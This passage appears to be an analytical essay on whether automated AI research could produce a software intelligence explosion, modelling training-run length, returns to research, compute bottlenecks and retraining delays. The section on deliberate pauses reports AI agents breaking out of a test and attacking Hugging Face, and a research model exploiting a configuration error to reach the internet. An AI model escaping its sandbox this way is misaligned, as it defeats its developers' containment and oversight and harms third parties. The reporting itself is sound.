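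Algorithms also improve while a developer waits, so the same chips can later train a better model. The growth rates of chips and algorithms add together. Sevilla and colleagues used a study of image recognition in which algorithms became 44 times more efficient over seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. Adding this to the chip rate of 0.281 reduces the best length for a training run to 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or 1.22 years. Training budgets were growing even faster, at about 1.03 a year, and including them shortens it to about half a year.

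| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.55 years |
| Chips and software | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row matters because developers can add new chips to a run that has already started. A growing budget is then no reason to wait, since later money can still buy chips for the same run. If only better chips and growing budgets are counted, the best run length returns to 3.55 years. Sevilla and colleagues added a case with software progress in May 2026, which shortens the best length to 10.2 months. They assume that the developer fixes the training method at the start, so starting early means using an older method even on chips added later.

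They expected even these figures to be too high. Developers dislike tying up money in long projects when they cannot predict progress, and those who rent chips have a reason to wait and then use many for a short time. Long runs are also hard to keep going. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 machines, breakdowns were so frequent that the team could not train for more than a day or two without stopping, according to its training log.

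Epoch AI later updated the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. It left out budgets, on the grounds that developers can now add chips during a run:

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx 0.715 \text{ years} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

Uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The same analysis covers 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training times grew about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training runs instead started from Forethought's figure of three months in March 2025 and grew at the same rate, they would not reach 8.6 months until spring 2028.

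Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth would slow once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that runs stop getting longer once they reach a year, which puts the slowdown in March 2029.

In this formula, the faster progress is, the shorter the best training run. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, algorithms would improve ninefold a year and the best length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. At ten times the pace, it would be about one month. So if self-improvement is rapid, developers may not keep training each model for as long as they do now. But the formula does not account for whether a one-month run could produce a model good enough to be worth having.

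### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory that training runs have a maximum worthwhile length. It used 95 past runs, after excluding most of a larger dataset because the entries lacked a training time. The longest run, in 2019, lasted six months. That exceeded the theory's strictest limit, which the post had recalculated at 5.4 months, but none of the others.

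The evidence for the reasoning behind the limits was weaker. Developers who delay runs to get better chips should be using recent ones, but the chips in the average run were about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Longer runs did not use less efficient chips than shorter runs in the same year, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said in correspondence that researchers do not plan around hardware progress because it comes in large, unpredictable jumps. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing its hardware partway through.

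The formula's smooth growth is a problem because new chips come out only every year or two. Most training runs are shorter than that, so delaying the start by a month usually gets a developer the same chips.

One of the tests is less damaging to the theory than it looks because, like Epoch's model, it charges each run the full purchase price of its chips, however briefly the run uses them. Longer runs therefore appear to get more computing per dollar almost automatically. The test found that they got much more, even among the largest runs, whereas a developer already at the optimum would gain nothing from a longer run. In reality, a developer that finishes a three-month run still owns the chips and can use them for something else. This reuse is a better objection to the theory than the correlation, because it removes much of the reason to make a run long.

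Sevilla and colleagues had argued that the limits hold even if developers don't plan this way, because whoever happens to come closest to the best run length will have the most heavily trained model, and the rest will fall behind. That answers the complaint that nobody does the calculation, but it doesn't account for the value of the chips after the run.

The post still describes the limits as plausible. Its crude extrapolation puts the longest run in 2030 at 6.6 months, less than Epoch AI's trend suggests for 2027. Either figure is a good reason to doubt that runs will stretch to several years, but they don't explain why frontier runs take about three months, well below both.

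### What keeps a run from getting much shorter

A three-month training run would take more than one month on three times as many chips, because training does not divide perfectly among them. In pretraining, the chips split a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the weights, and combine their results before moving on to the next batch. Each update depends on the one before, so extra chips can speed up each update, but the updates must still happen in order. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond some size each extra example adds very little.

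In a hypothetical training run, each update takes 10 seconds of computing, which can be split among more chips, and 1 second of communication, which stays fixed. With ten times as many chips, the computing takes 1 second and the whole update takes 2 seconds instead of 11. This 5.5-fold speedup shortens a 90-day run to about 16 days. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take about 8 days. In practice, adding chips also makes communication harder and breakdowns more frequent.

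Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters of chips, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a developer with more chips would usually rather train a better model than finish one sooner.

Reinforcement learning has a delay of its own, because the model must finish a task before anyone can grade it. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but the model learns from them in successive rounds. If training takes 1,000 rounds and each attempt lasts an hour, the attempts alone take 42 days. If each attempt lasts 8 hours, the attempts take 333 days. Developers can reduce the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

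In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave two reasons to expect AI progress to slow. As tasks lengthen, a model does days of work for a single grade, so it learns less from each unit of computing. Developers had also multiplied the computing power for reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3, and they could not immediately do so again. Progress nevertheless seemed fast, and perhaps faster than before, so Patel offered money for an explanation.

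Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggested that developers may have learned to get far more out of the same chips, mostly by removing mistakes. He cites a story that the first attempt at training GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the total, which can ruin the result. Fixing a mistake like that could more than make up for much longer tasks. In the example above, training on 8-hour tasks would take no longer than training on 1-hour tasks if the model needed only 125 rounds instead of 1,000.

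He also argued that a model can become more capable without becoming more intelligent, for instance by becoming more persistent. In a well-known Apple paper, models failed at a puzzle with many hundreds of steps because they refused to attempt them all, although they could easily have written a program to solve it. If persistence learned on one-hour tasks carries over to ten-hour ones, the developer may not need many ten-hour tasks in training.

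Goedecke also suggests that progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, since people find it hard to judge a model about as clever as they are. This is less convincing, because METR's time horizons don't depend on such impressions and kept rising until METR ran out of tasks. He has no figures on how long reinforcement learning takes inside a company, so his explanations are guesses. OpenAI's gaps between releases did not grow as its models took on longer tasks, at least up to the spring of 2026, which suggests something was making up for the delay.

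### When developers stop on purpose

In 2026 two of the leading developers deliberately stopped or postponed training. In July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July it shut down the system that runs model-written code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August the company said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

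OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring, one of the new safeguards, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Unlike a pause, this demand recurs in every generation, and developers have to find the chips to meet it.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed this three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause lasted 11 days.

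Such pauses probably lengthen a generation by less than their own duration, because people and chips can be moved to other work. On 7 August OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, a model it suspected of having dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so total use hardly changed. Some of that work may have produced results that Astra or its successors could use later.

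On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

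During the delay, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. It also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and planned to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, but Amodei expected them to make up for only part of the lost time. The transfers may also slow later research. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

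Anthropic also introduced a wait at the other end of the cycle, and will not use a new frontier model to help build later ones for the first 14 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's unreleased models finished training a month or two apart in the summer and autumn of 2026, so with a wait that long, a model would often have a successor before it was allowed to do any research.

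The wait applies to every generation, so over four generations it totals about 8 weeks if each wait is 14 days, and almost a year if each is 90 days.

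## How much each generation gains, and how many are needed

Nobody can say how many generations self-improvement needs without first choosing a goal and estimating the gain per generation. If the goal is to make software $G$ times as efficient, and each generation makes it $m$ times as efficient, the number of generations is

$$n = \frac{\ln G}{\ln m}$$

A thousandfold improvement takes about ten generations if each one doubles efficiency, five if each quadruples it, and three if each multiplies it by ten. At six months per generation, ten generations take five years and three take a year and a half. People who agree on how long a generation takes can therefore still disagree widely about the total time if they expect different gains from each one.

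The goal is also hard to choose. A thousandfold gain in efficiency lets a developer run a thousand times as many copies of the same model on the same chips, but the copies may not be able to do anything new. The developer could instead use the gain to train a more capable model, but nobody knows how large a gain it would take to produce one that could transform an industry. Most studies avoid choosing a goal by counting doublings of efficiency and testing whether each comes sooner than the last.

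### The standard equation

The usual equation comes from the economics of growth, where it relates the number of researchers in an economy to the growth of productivity. For AI software, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$ to get the growth rate:

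$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Automation changes this because better software also means more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed amount of computing power $C$. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so $L = CA$, and the growth rate becomes

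$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up as software improves if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If $r$ is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The ratio $r$ is known as the returns to research. Research labour and software efficiency can both grow at steady rates only if $\lambda$ times the growth rate of labour equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency. So $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the labour makes software about 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run about 2.8 times as many automated researchers, which is more than the doubling that produced the gain.

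Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Then $2^{5(\lambda-\beta)} = 2$, so $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$, and each doubling takes $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$ times as long as the last, or about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first five take

$$12 \times \frac{1 - 0.5}{1 - 0.87} \approx 46 \text{ months}$$

At a constant pace, the first five doublings would take 60 months, so the feedback saves just over a year. With the feedback, the next five take 23 months. The table gives the totals for other values of $\lambda - \beta$, again assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months.

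| $\lambda - \beta$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 81 months | 242 months |
| 0 | Same length | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 46 months | 70 months |
| 0.4 | 24% shorter | 37 months | 46 months |

The slowest case takes about twice as long as the fastest to reach a 32-fold gain, and five times as long to reach a thousandfold gain. The value of $\lambda - \beta$ therefore matters much more for distant goals than for near ones.

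The equation leaves out the time needed to train each new model, since it treats every improvement as immediately available to the researchers. Taken literally, it also gives infinite efficiency in a finite time whenever $r$ is above 1, which is physically impossible.

### Different quantities called r

Some papers write the feedback as $dA/dt = kA^p$ and call the exponent $r$, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research, which $r$ stands for here. In the notation above, the growth exponent is $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. The two are easy to confuse because $p$ is above 1 exactly when $r$ is. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $r$ is 1.5 and $p$ is 1.2. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, both are 1.2. Progress accelerates at the same rate in the two cases because $\lambda - \beta$ is the same, so $r$ alone determines whether progress speeds up but not how quickly.

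Papers also differ in what they count as research effort. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what happens when the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Older work on returns to research often measured effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. This gives a higher $r$ because more inputs grow together. Other papers reduce $r$ to account for scarce experiment compute before reporting it. An $r$ of 1.2 after that reduction is a stronger sign of an explosion than 1.4 without it.

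### Estimates from past research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared existing estimates of how quickly software had improved in each field with the number of papers published there, which they counted in the OpenAlex database and used as a proxy for the number of researchers.

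Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision was 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The data for computer vision and reinforcement learning are therefore compatible with progress that slows down after full automation.

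The measurements behind these estimates are weak. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that contributed a lot to residual connections, which language models commonly use. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would probably raise $r$, since academic research has grown more slowly than research at companies. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates omit post-training improvements, and including them would also raise $r$.

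As an alternative to counting papers, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. With computing weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, $r$ is about 0.96, just under the threshold. But some of the efficiency gains came from researchers outside OpenAI, whose effort this method leaves out. Including that effort would again tend to raise the figure.

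Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to work out how fast progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold gain, which would take about 17 months.

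If each generation still took six months, staying on this path would require the first generation to make software 2.6 times as efficient, the second about 5 times and the third well over 100 times. So an explosion could take very few generations, but only if each one brought a much larger gain than the one before.

The 17-month figure is sensitive to $\lambda$, and a value of 1.40 is odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never duplicated each other's work. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 and the same $r$, reaching ten times the pace would take about 32 months. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when automated researchers take over, which would shorten the time. Chan and colleagues also assume that $r$ stays at its estimated level and that nothing else holds progress back. They accept that $r$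 must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Whether more researchers need more chips

The estimates of $r$ come from years when developers gained chips as well as researchers. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips available for their experiments. The most important dispute about $r$ is probably over how much this difference matters.

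Ho and Whitfill considered a formula in which research input $F$ depends on experiment compute $K$ and labour $L$:

$$F = K^{\epsilon} L^{1-\epsilon}$$

They estimated $\epsilon$ at about two-thirds, from a guess that computing takes up 59% to 75% of research spending. If $K$ stays fixed, doubling the labour then raises research input by only 26%, because $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. The quantity that has to exceed 1 becomes $(1-\epsilon)\lambda/\beta$, a third of the original estimate. All their central estimates then fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

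If the same reduction were applied to the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, five doublings would take 55 months instead of 14.

The formula may still be too generous, because it lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of chips. A more general version has a parameter $\rho$ for how well one input can replace the other:

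$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is negative, fixed compute caps research input however many researchers there are. With $\rho = -0.2$ and equal weights, the cap is $2^5 = 32$ times the starting level, which matches the roughly 30-fold limit given in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With $\rho = -1$, unlimited researchers would only double research input. That post also quotes Epoch AI saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly compute and researchers depend on each other.

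A 30-fold speedup would not last long. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a given research input can achieve, so five doublings would cancel a 32-fold speedup. A low ceiling can therefore prevent a sustained explosion but still allow a short burst.

History gives some reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by several orders of magnitude, and if the two were strict complements, one of them should already have become a hard limit. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the post's author found this argument fairly compelling and moved towards values of $\rho$ closer to zero, but thought it was weaker if the scarce input was experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so a developer with more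 chips can't necessarily run many more such experiments.

Developers may need large experiments because some ideas only work at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that, roughly, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a large advantage in big training runs but a fairly small one in small runs.

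*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that retrained old network designs with and without individual innovations, to try to separate improvements that depend on scale from those that don't. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If developers stopped adding chips, they would keep the scale-dependent gains they already had but might find fewer new ones. In that case, past growth is a poor guide to what automated researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

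Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but that may not remove the bottleneck. The same algorithms also make the final training run more productive, so if a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of that run, the number a developer has the compute to run stays the same. Chan and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't think anyone has established that experiments do have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones. Automated researchers might get better at this, and might also favour methods that need fewer experiments.

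Ho and Whitfill propose settling this by experiment. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and see how much progress each group makes, or test whether the ideas that do best in small runs also do best in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest tests. Some reduction in $r$ seems hard to avoid, but until someone runs these experiments, a full two-thirds is little more than an educated guess.

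### The work that remains for people

Even with plenty of chips, automated researchers might have to wait for people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, generalises the earlier example of a laboratory that speeds up only half its work. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the total speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI did 95% of the work instantly, the whole would take one-twentieth of the time, because the other 5% would take as long as before. A tenfold speedup requires AI to be able to do at least 90% of the work. A few tasks that are hard to automate can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a huge automated workforce.

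The usual reply is that $f$, the share of work that only people can do, doesn't stay fixed. If it halves every year, the highest possible speedup doubles every year, and the remaining human work never permanently limits progress. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also say they have no data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

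Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, doubts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that the remaining tasks will disappear so easily. He accepts that models already help to improve their successors, but argues that this would cause an explosion only if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent that, and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

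One of Lambert's arguments is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. AutoML, a field that tried to automate the choice of network designs and settings, is a precedent. It attracted great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed how he worked.

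He also thinks extra agents soon stop helping. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest similar solutions. A smaller obstacle, according to *Lossy self-improvement*, is that company leaders will keep deciding who gets the chips and are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to AI systems working alone.

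The parameter $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated ideas, so the estimates of $r$ already allow for them to some extent. But those estimates come from fields that grew gradually, and they are a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold increase in the workforce. The limit on how many agents a researcher can supervise matters only while people do the supervising, and the argument for an explosion concerns AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including deciding what other agents should do. Company leaders would also have a strong reason to give such systems more chips, because cheaper software would quickly repay the cost.

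It is unclear whether models will develop the judgment to organise research. Lambert expects them to struggle, as people do, to find work for hundreds of agents. Kirgis and colleagues found poor judgment in AI agents, which supports his view, at least for models of mid-2026.

His forecast is hard to test because he gives no unit for progress. On a scale that counts doublings of efficiency, steady exponential growth is a straight line, so "linear" progress could mean that $r$ is close to 1. If he instead means that efficiency rises by the same amount each year, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, which is much more pessimistic.

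### Two kinds of progress that depend on each other

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same argument, no number of copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

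Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Suppose there are $L$ human researchers, AI supplies as much labour as $X$ researchers, and AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks. Total research output then cannot exceed either of these limits:

$$L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

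Here $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If $\sigma$ is 0, every task is indispensable and the limit on the right is the same as in Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times as fast. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the same 90% allows a speedup of up to about 370, so modest substitution between tasks makes the remaining human work much less of an obstacle.

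Efficiency alone can't cause an explosion, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace of progress. Capability alone can't either, because a more capable model running on the same chips at the same efficiency has to spread the same amount of work over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, and the lower return determines the long-run acceleration.

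The returns on efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, compounded continuously, which gives returns of 1.07. The returns on capability are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli therefore used METR's time horizons and the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks, and assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. By this method, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more computing power, the returns on capability are 3.45.

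Both figures are above 1, but efficiency only just. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and only the efficiency condition failed in another 37%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of all draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

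The finding that efficiency is the weaker side is also uncertain. Estimates of its growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would put the returns between 0.1 and 1.4. The highest estimate comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and the lowest includes only improvements that don't depend on scale.

The capability figure is probably too high, because it is calculated as if length were the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. Time horizons are a poor measure of whether a model can choose a good question. If that kind of judgment improves more slowly than time horizons, people will do more of the work than Tadepalli's calculation implies, and capability could still be the obstacle.

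Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, and including it would make an explosion less likely. Including other omitted factors would make one more likely. The model never reaches full automation, and it would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. That understates what such an AI could do if one excellent idea is worth more than any number of ordinary ones.

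Knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%. Both conditions held in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Leading developers could measure this growth rate on their own models, but outsiders have to infer it from prices and published papers.

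## Whether retraining from scratch holds the loop back

The equation for research progress leaves out any delay between finding an improvement and benefiting from it. A better training method doesn't improve existing models, so a developer has to train a new one, and pretraining a frontier model takes about three months. On this argument, self-improvement can go no faster than training, however clever the automated researchers are.

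The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. An improvement in software helps only after a developer has trained a new model with it.
2. The new model has to start from scratch, so nothing carries over from the training of the old one.
3. Training runs stay about as long as they are now.
4. Research makes little progress while the new model trains.

Research need not stall while a new model trains, because the old model can keep working. If the old model doubles training efficiency every month during a three-month run, the next run starts with methods eight times as efficient as those the last one started with. The developer has to wait until that next run to use the gains but doesn't lose them.

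### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

If a new training method needs half as much computing, a developer can use the same chips to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much self-improvement would slow if developers did some of each.

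Forethought's median guess was that, once AI does all AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For simplicity, Forethought assumed that research and training happen one after the other. Suppose research takes 6 months and training takes 3. After five doublings, all used to make better models, research takes 3 months but training still takes 3, so the cycle has only shortened from 9 months to 6. The developer then uses a sixth doubling entirely to train an equally good model with half the computing. Training falls to 1.5 months and the cycle to 4.5. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, which takes about 20% longer.

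Retraining from scratch adds one doubling of software to the number needed before the pace of progress doubles. The addition is the same however fast progress would otherwise accelerate, so it matters most in the fastest scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of software, it takes two with retraining. Forethought also warned that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if developers can't divide the training among enough chips.

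Six is the right count only if the extra doubling costs nothing else. But in the equation for research progress, every doubling of efficiency makes the next one harder to find, and a doubling spent on shorter runs brings no better researchers to make up for that. Suppose $x$ doublings go into better models and one into shorter runs. Research becomes twice as fast when

$$\lambda x - \beta(x + 1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1+\beta}{\lambda-\beta}$$

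With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $x$ is 7 and the total is eight doublings. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the total is 11. Without retraining, both pairs give five. Progress still accelerates whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so the need to retrain doesn't prevent an explosion by itself. However, the pace takes between one and a half and just over two times as long to double, which is much more than a 20% increase.

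Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could be ten times as fast after 17 months, but they leave out retraining. If accounting for retraining adds one extra doubling and has no other effect, the time rises to about 23 months. If the extra doubling also makes later ideas harder to find, it rises to about 38 months. In both cases, the developer has to make its training runs ten times shorter along the way.

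In a longer paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what happens if runs keep getting shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could make its runs three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If the first run takes time $t_1$ and each run takes a fraction $k$ of the time of the one before, the total for an endless series of runs is

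$$t_1 + kt_1 + k^2t_1 + \dots = \frac{t_1}{1-k}$$

If the first run takes two months, the total training time is 20 months when $k$ is 0.9 and 8 months when $k$ is 0.75. If a generation makes training four times as efficient, choosing $k = 0.75$ still leaves a threefold gain for improving the model itself.

Real training runs have some minimum length, but the very short runs add little to the total. At $k = 0.75$, the first eight runs take 216 of the 240 days, and the eighth still lasts 8 days. A minimum of about a week would therefore make little difference unless self-improvement needed more than about eight generations. However, the sum leaves out the research between runs, and Forethought conceded that there might not be enough efficiency to spare for shorter runs, since a developer might need all of it for better models just to keep the returns to research above 1.

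Some forecasts require extremely short training runs. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has AI progress speeding up as much as a hundredfold, training time included, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. If runs shrank in proportion, a three-month run would take less than a day.

### Why a spreadsheet gives a longer delay

Forethought also modelled the explosion in two spreadsheets and found that retraining makes it take two to three and a half times as long. Both spreadsheets start when a developer has just finished a 100-day training run and has an AI that can do all AI research, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025.

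In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the chips used for that run go to research, and every improvement takes effect at once. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half the chips go to research and half to training. The developer trains the same model continuously with the newest methods, so each day adds more effective training than the last. The model's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to its total effective training, which is the amount of computing the original methods would have needed to produce the same model.

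The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite, which no real system could reach. The cases differ in how quickly progress accelerates and in how long software initially takes to double if research labour stays fixed.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Initial doubling time | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
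| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The standard equation provides a check on the figures without retraining. If the pace doubles after $N$ doublings and the initial doubling time is $\tau$, the total time is about $N\tau/\ln 2$. For the second row, that is $3 \times 1.2/0.693$, or 5.2 months.

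Retraining slows the start because the new training adds to a total that took 100 days to build. Even with better methods, total effective training is only 1.6 times its original level after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100. The table in the note gives 13 times after 200 days, but the text gives 100 times. Forethought presented the work as rough, and this inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the exact months.

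Forethought attributed the longer delay to the spreadsheet's abrupt starting point. When it counted doublings, it assumed that developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days by the time progress was ten times as fast. The spreadsheet instead combines the tenfold pace with a run of the old length, as if full automation had arrived before anyone had adjusted. Starting with a 30-day run reduces the delay from a factor of about three to about two, which fits this explanation.

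But waiting causes only part of the delay. The spreadsheet with retraining gives research half as many chips, and in Forethought's model that alone doubles the time research takes. In the second row, it would turn 5 months into about 10, the same as the result with a 30-day run. Most of the delay in that case may therefore come from dividing the chips, which the simple count leaves out. The spreadsheet also accounts for later ideas becoming harder to find when efficiency is used for speed. This happens because researchers' productivity depends on effective training, which falls further behind efficiency as progress accelerates. Once the simple count includes this effect too, the two analyses are much closer.

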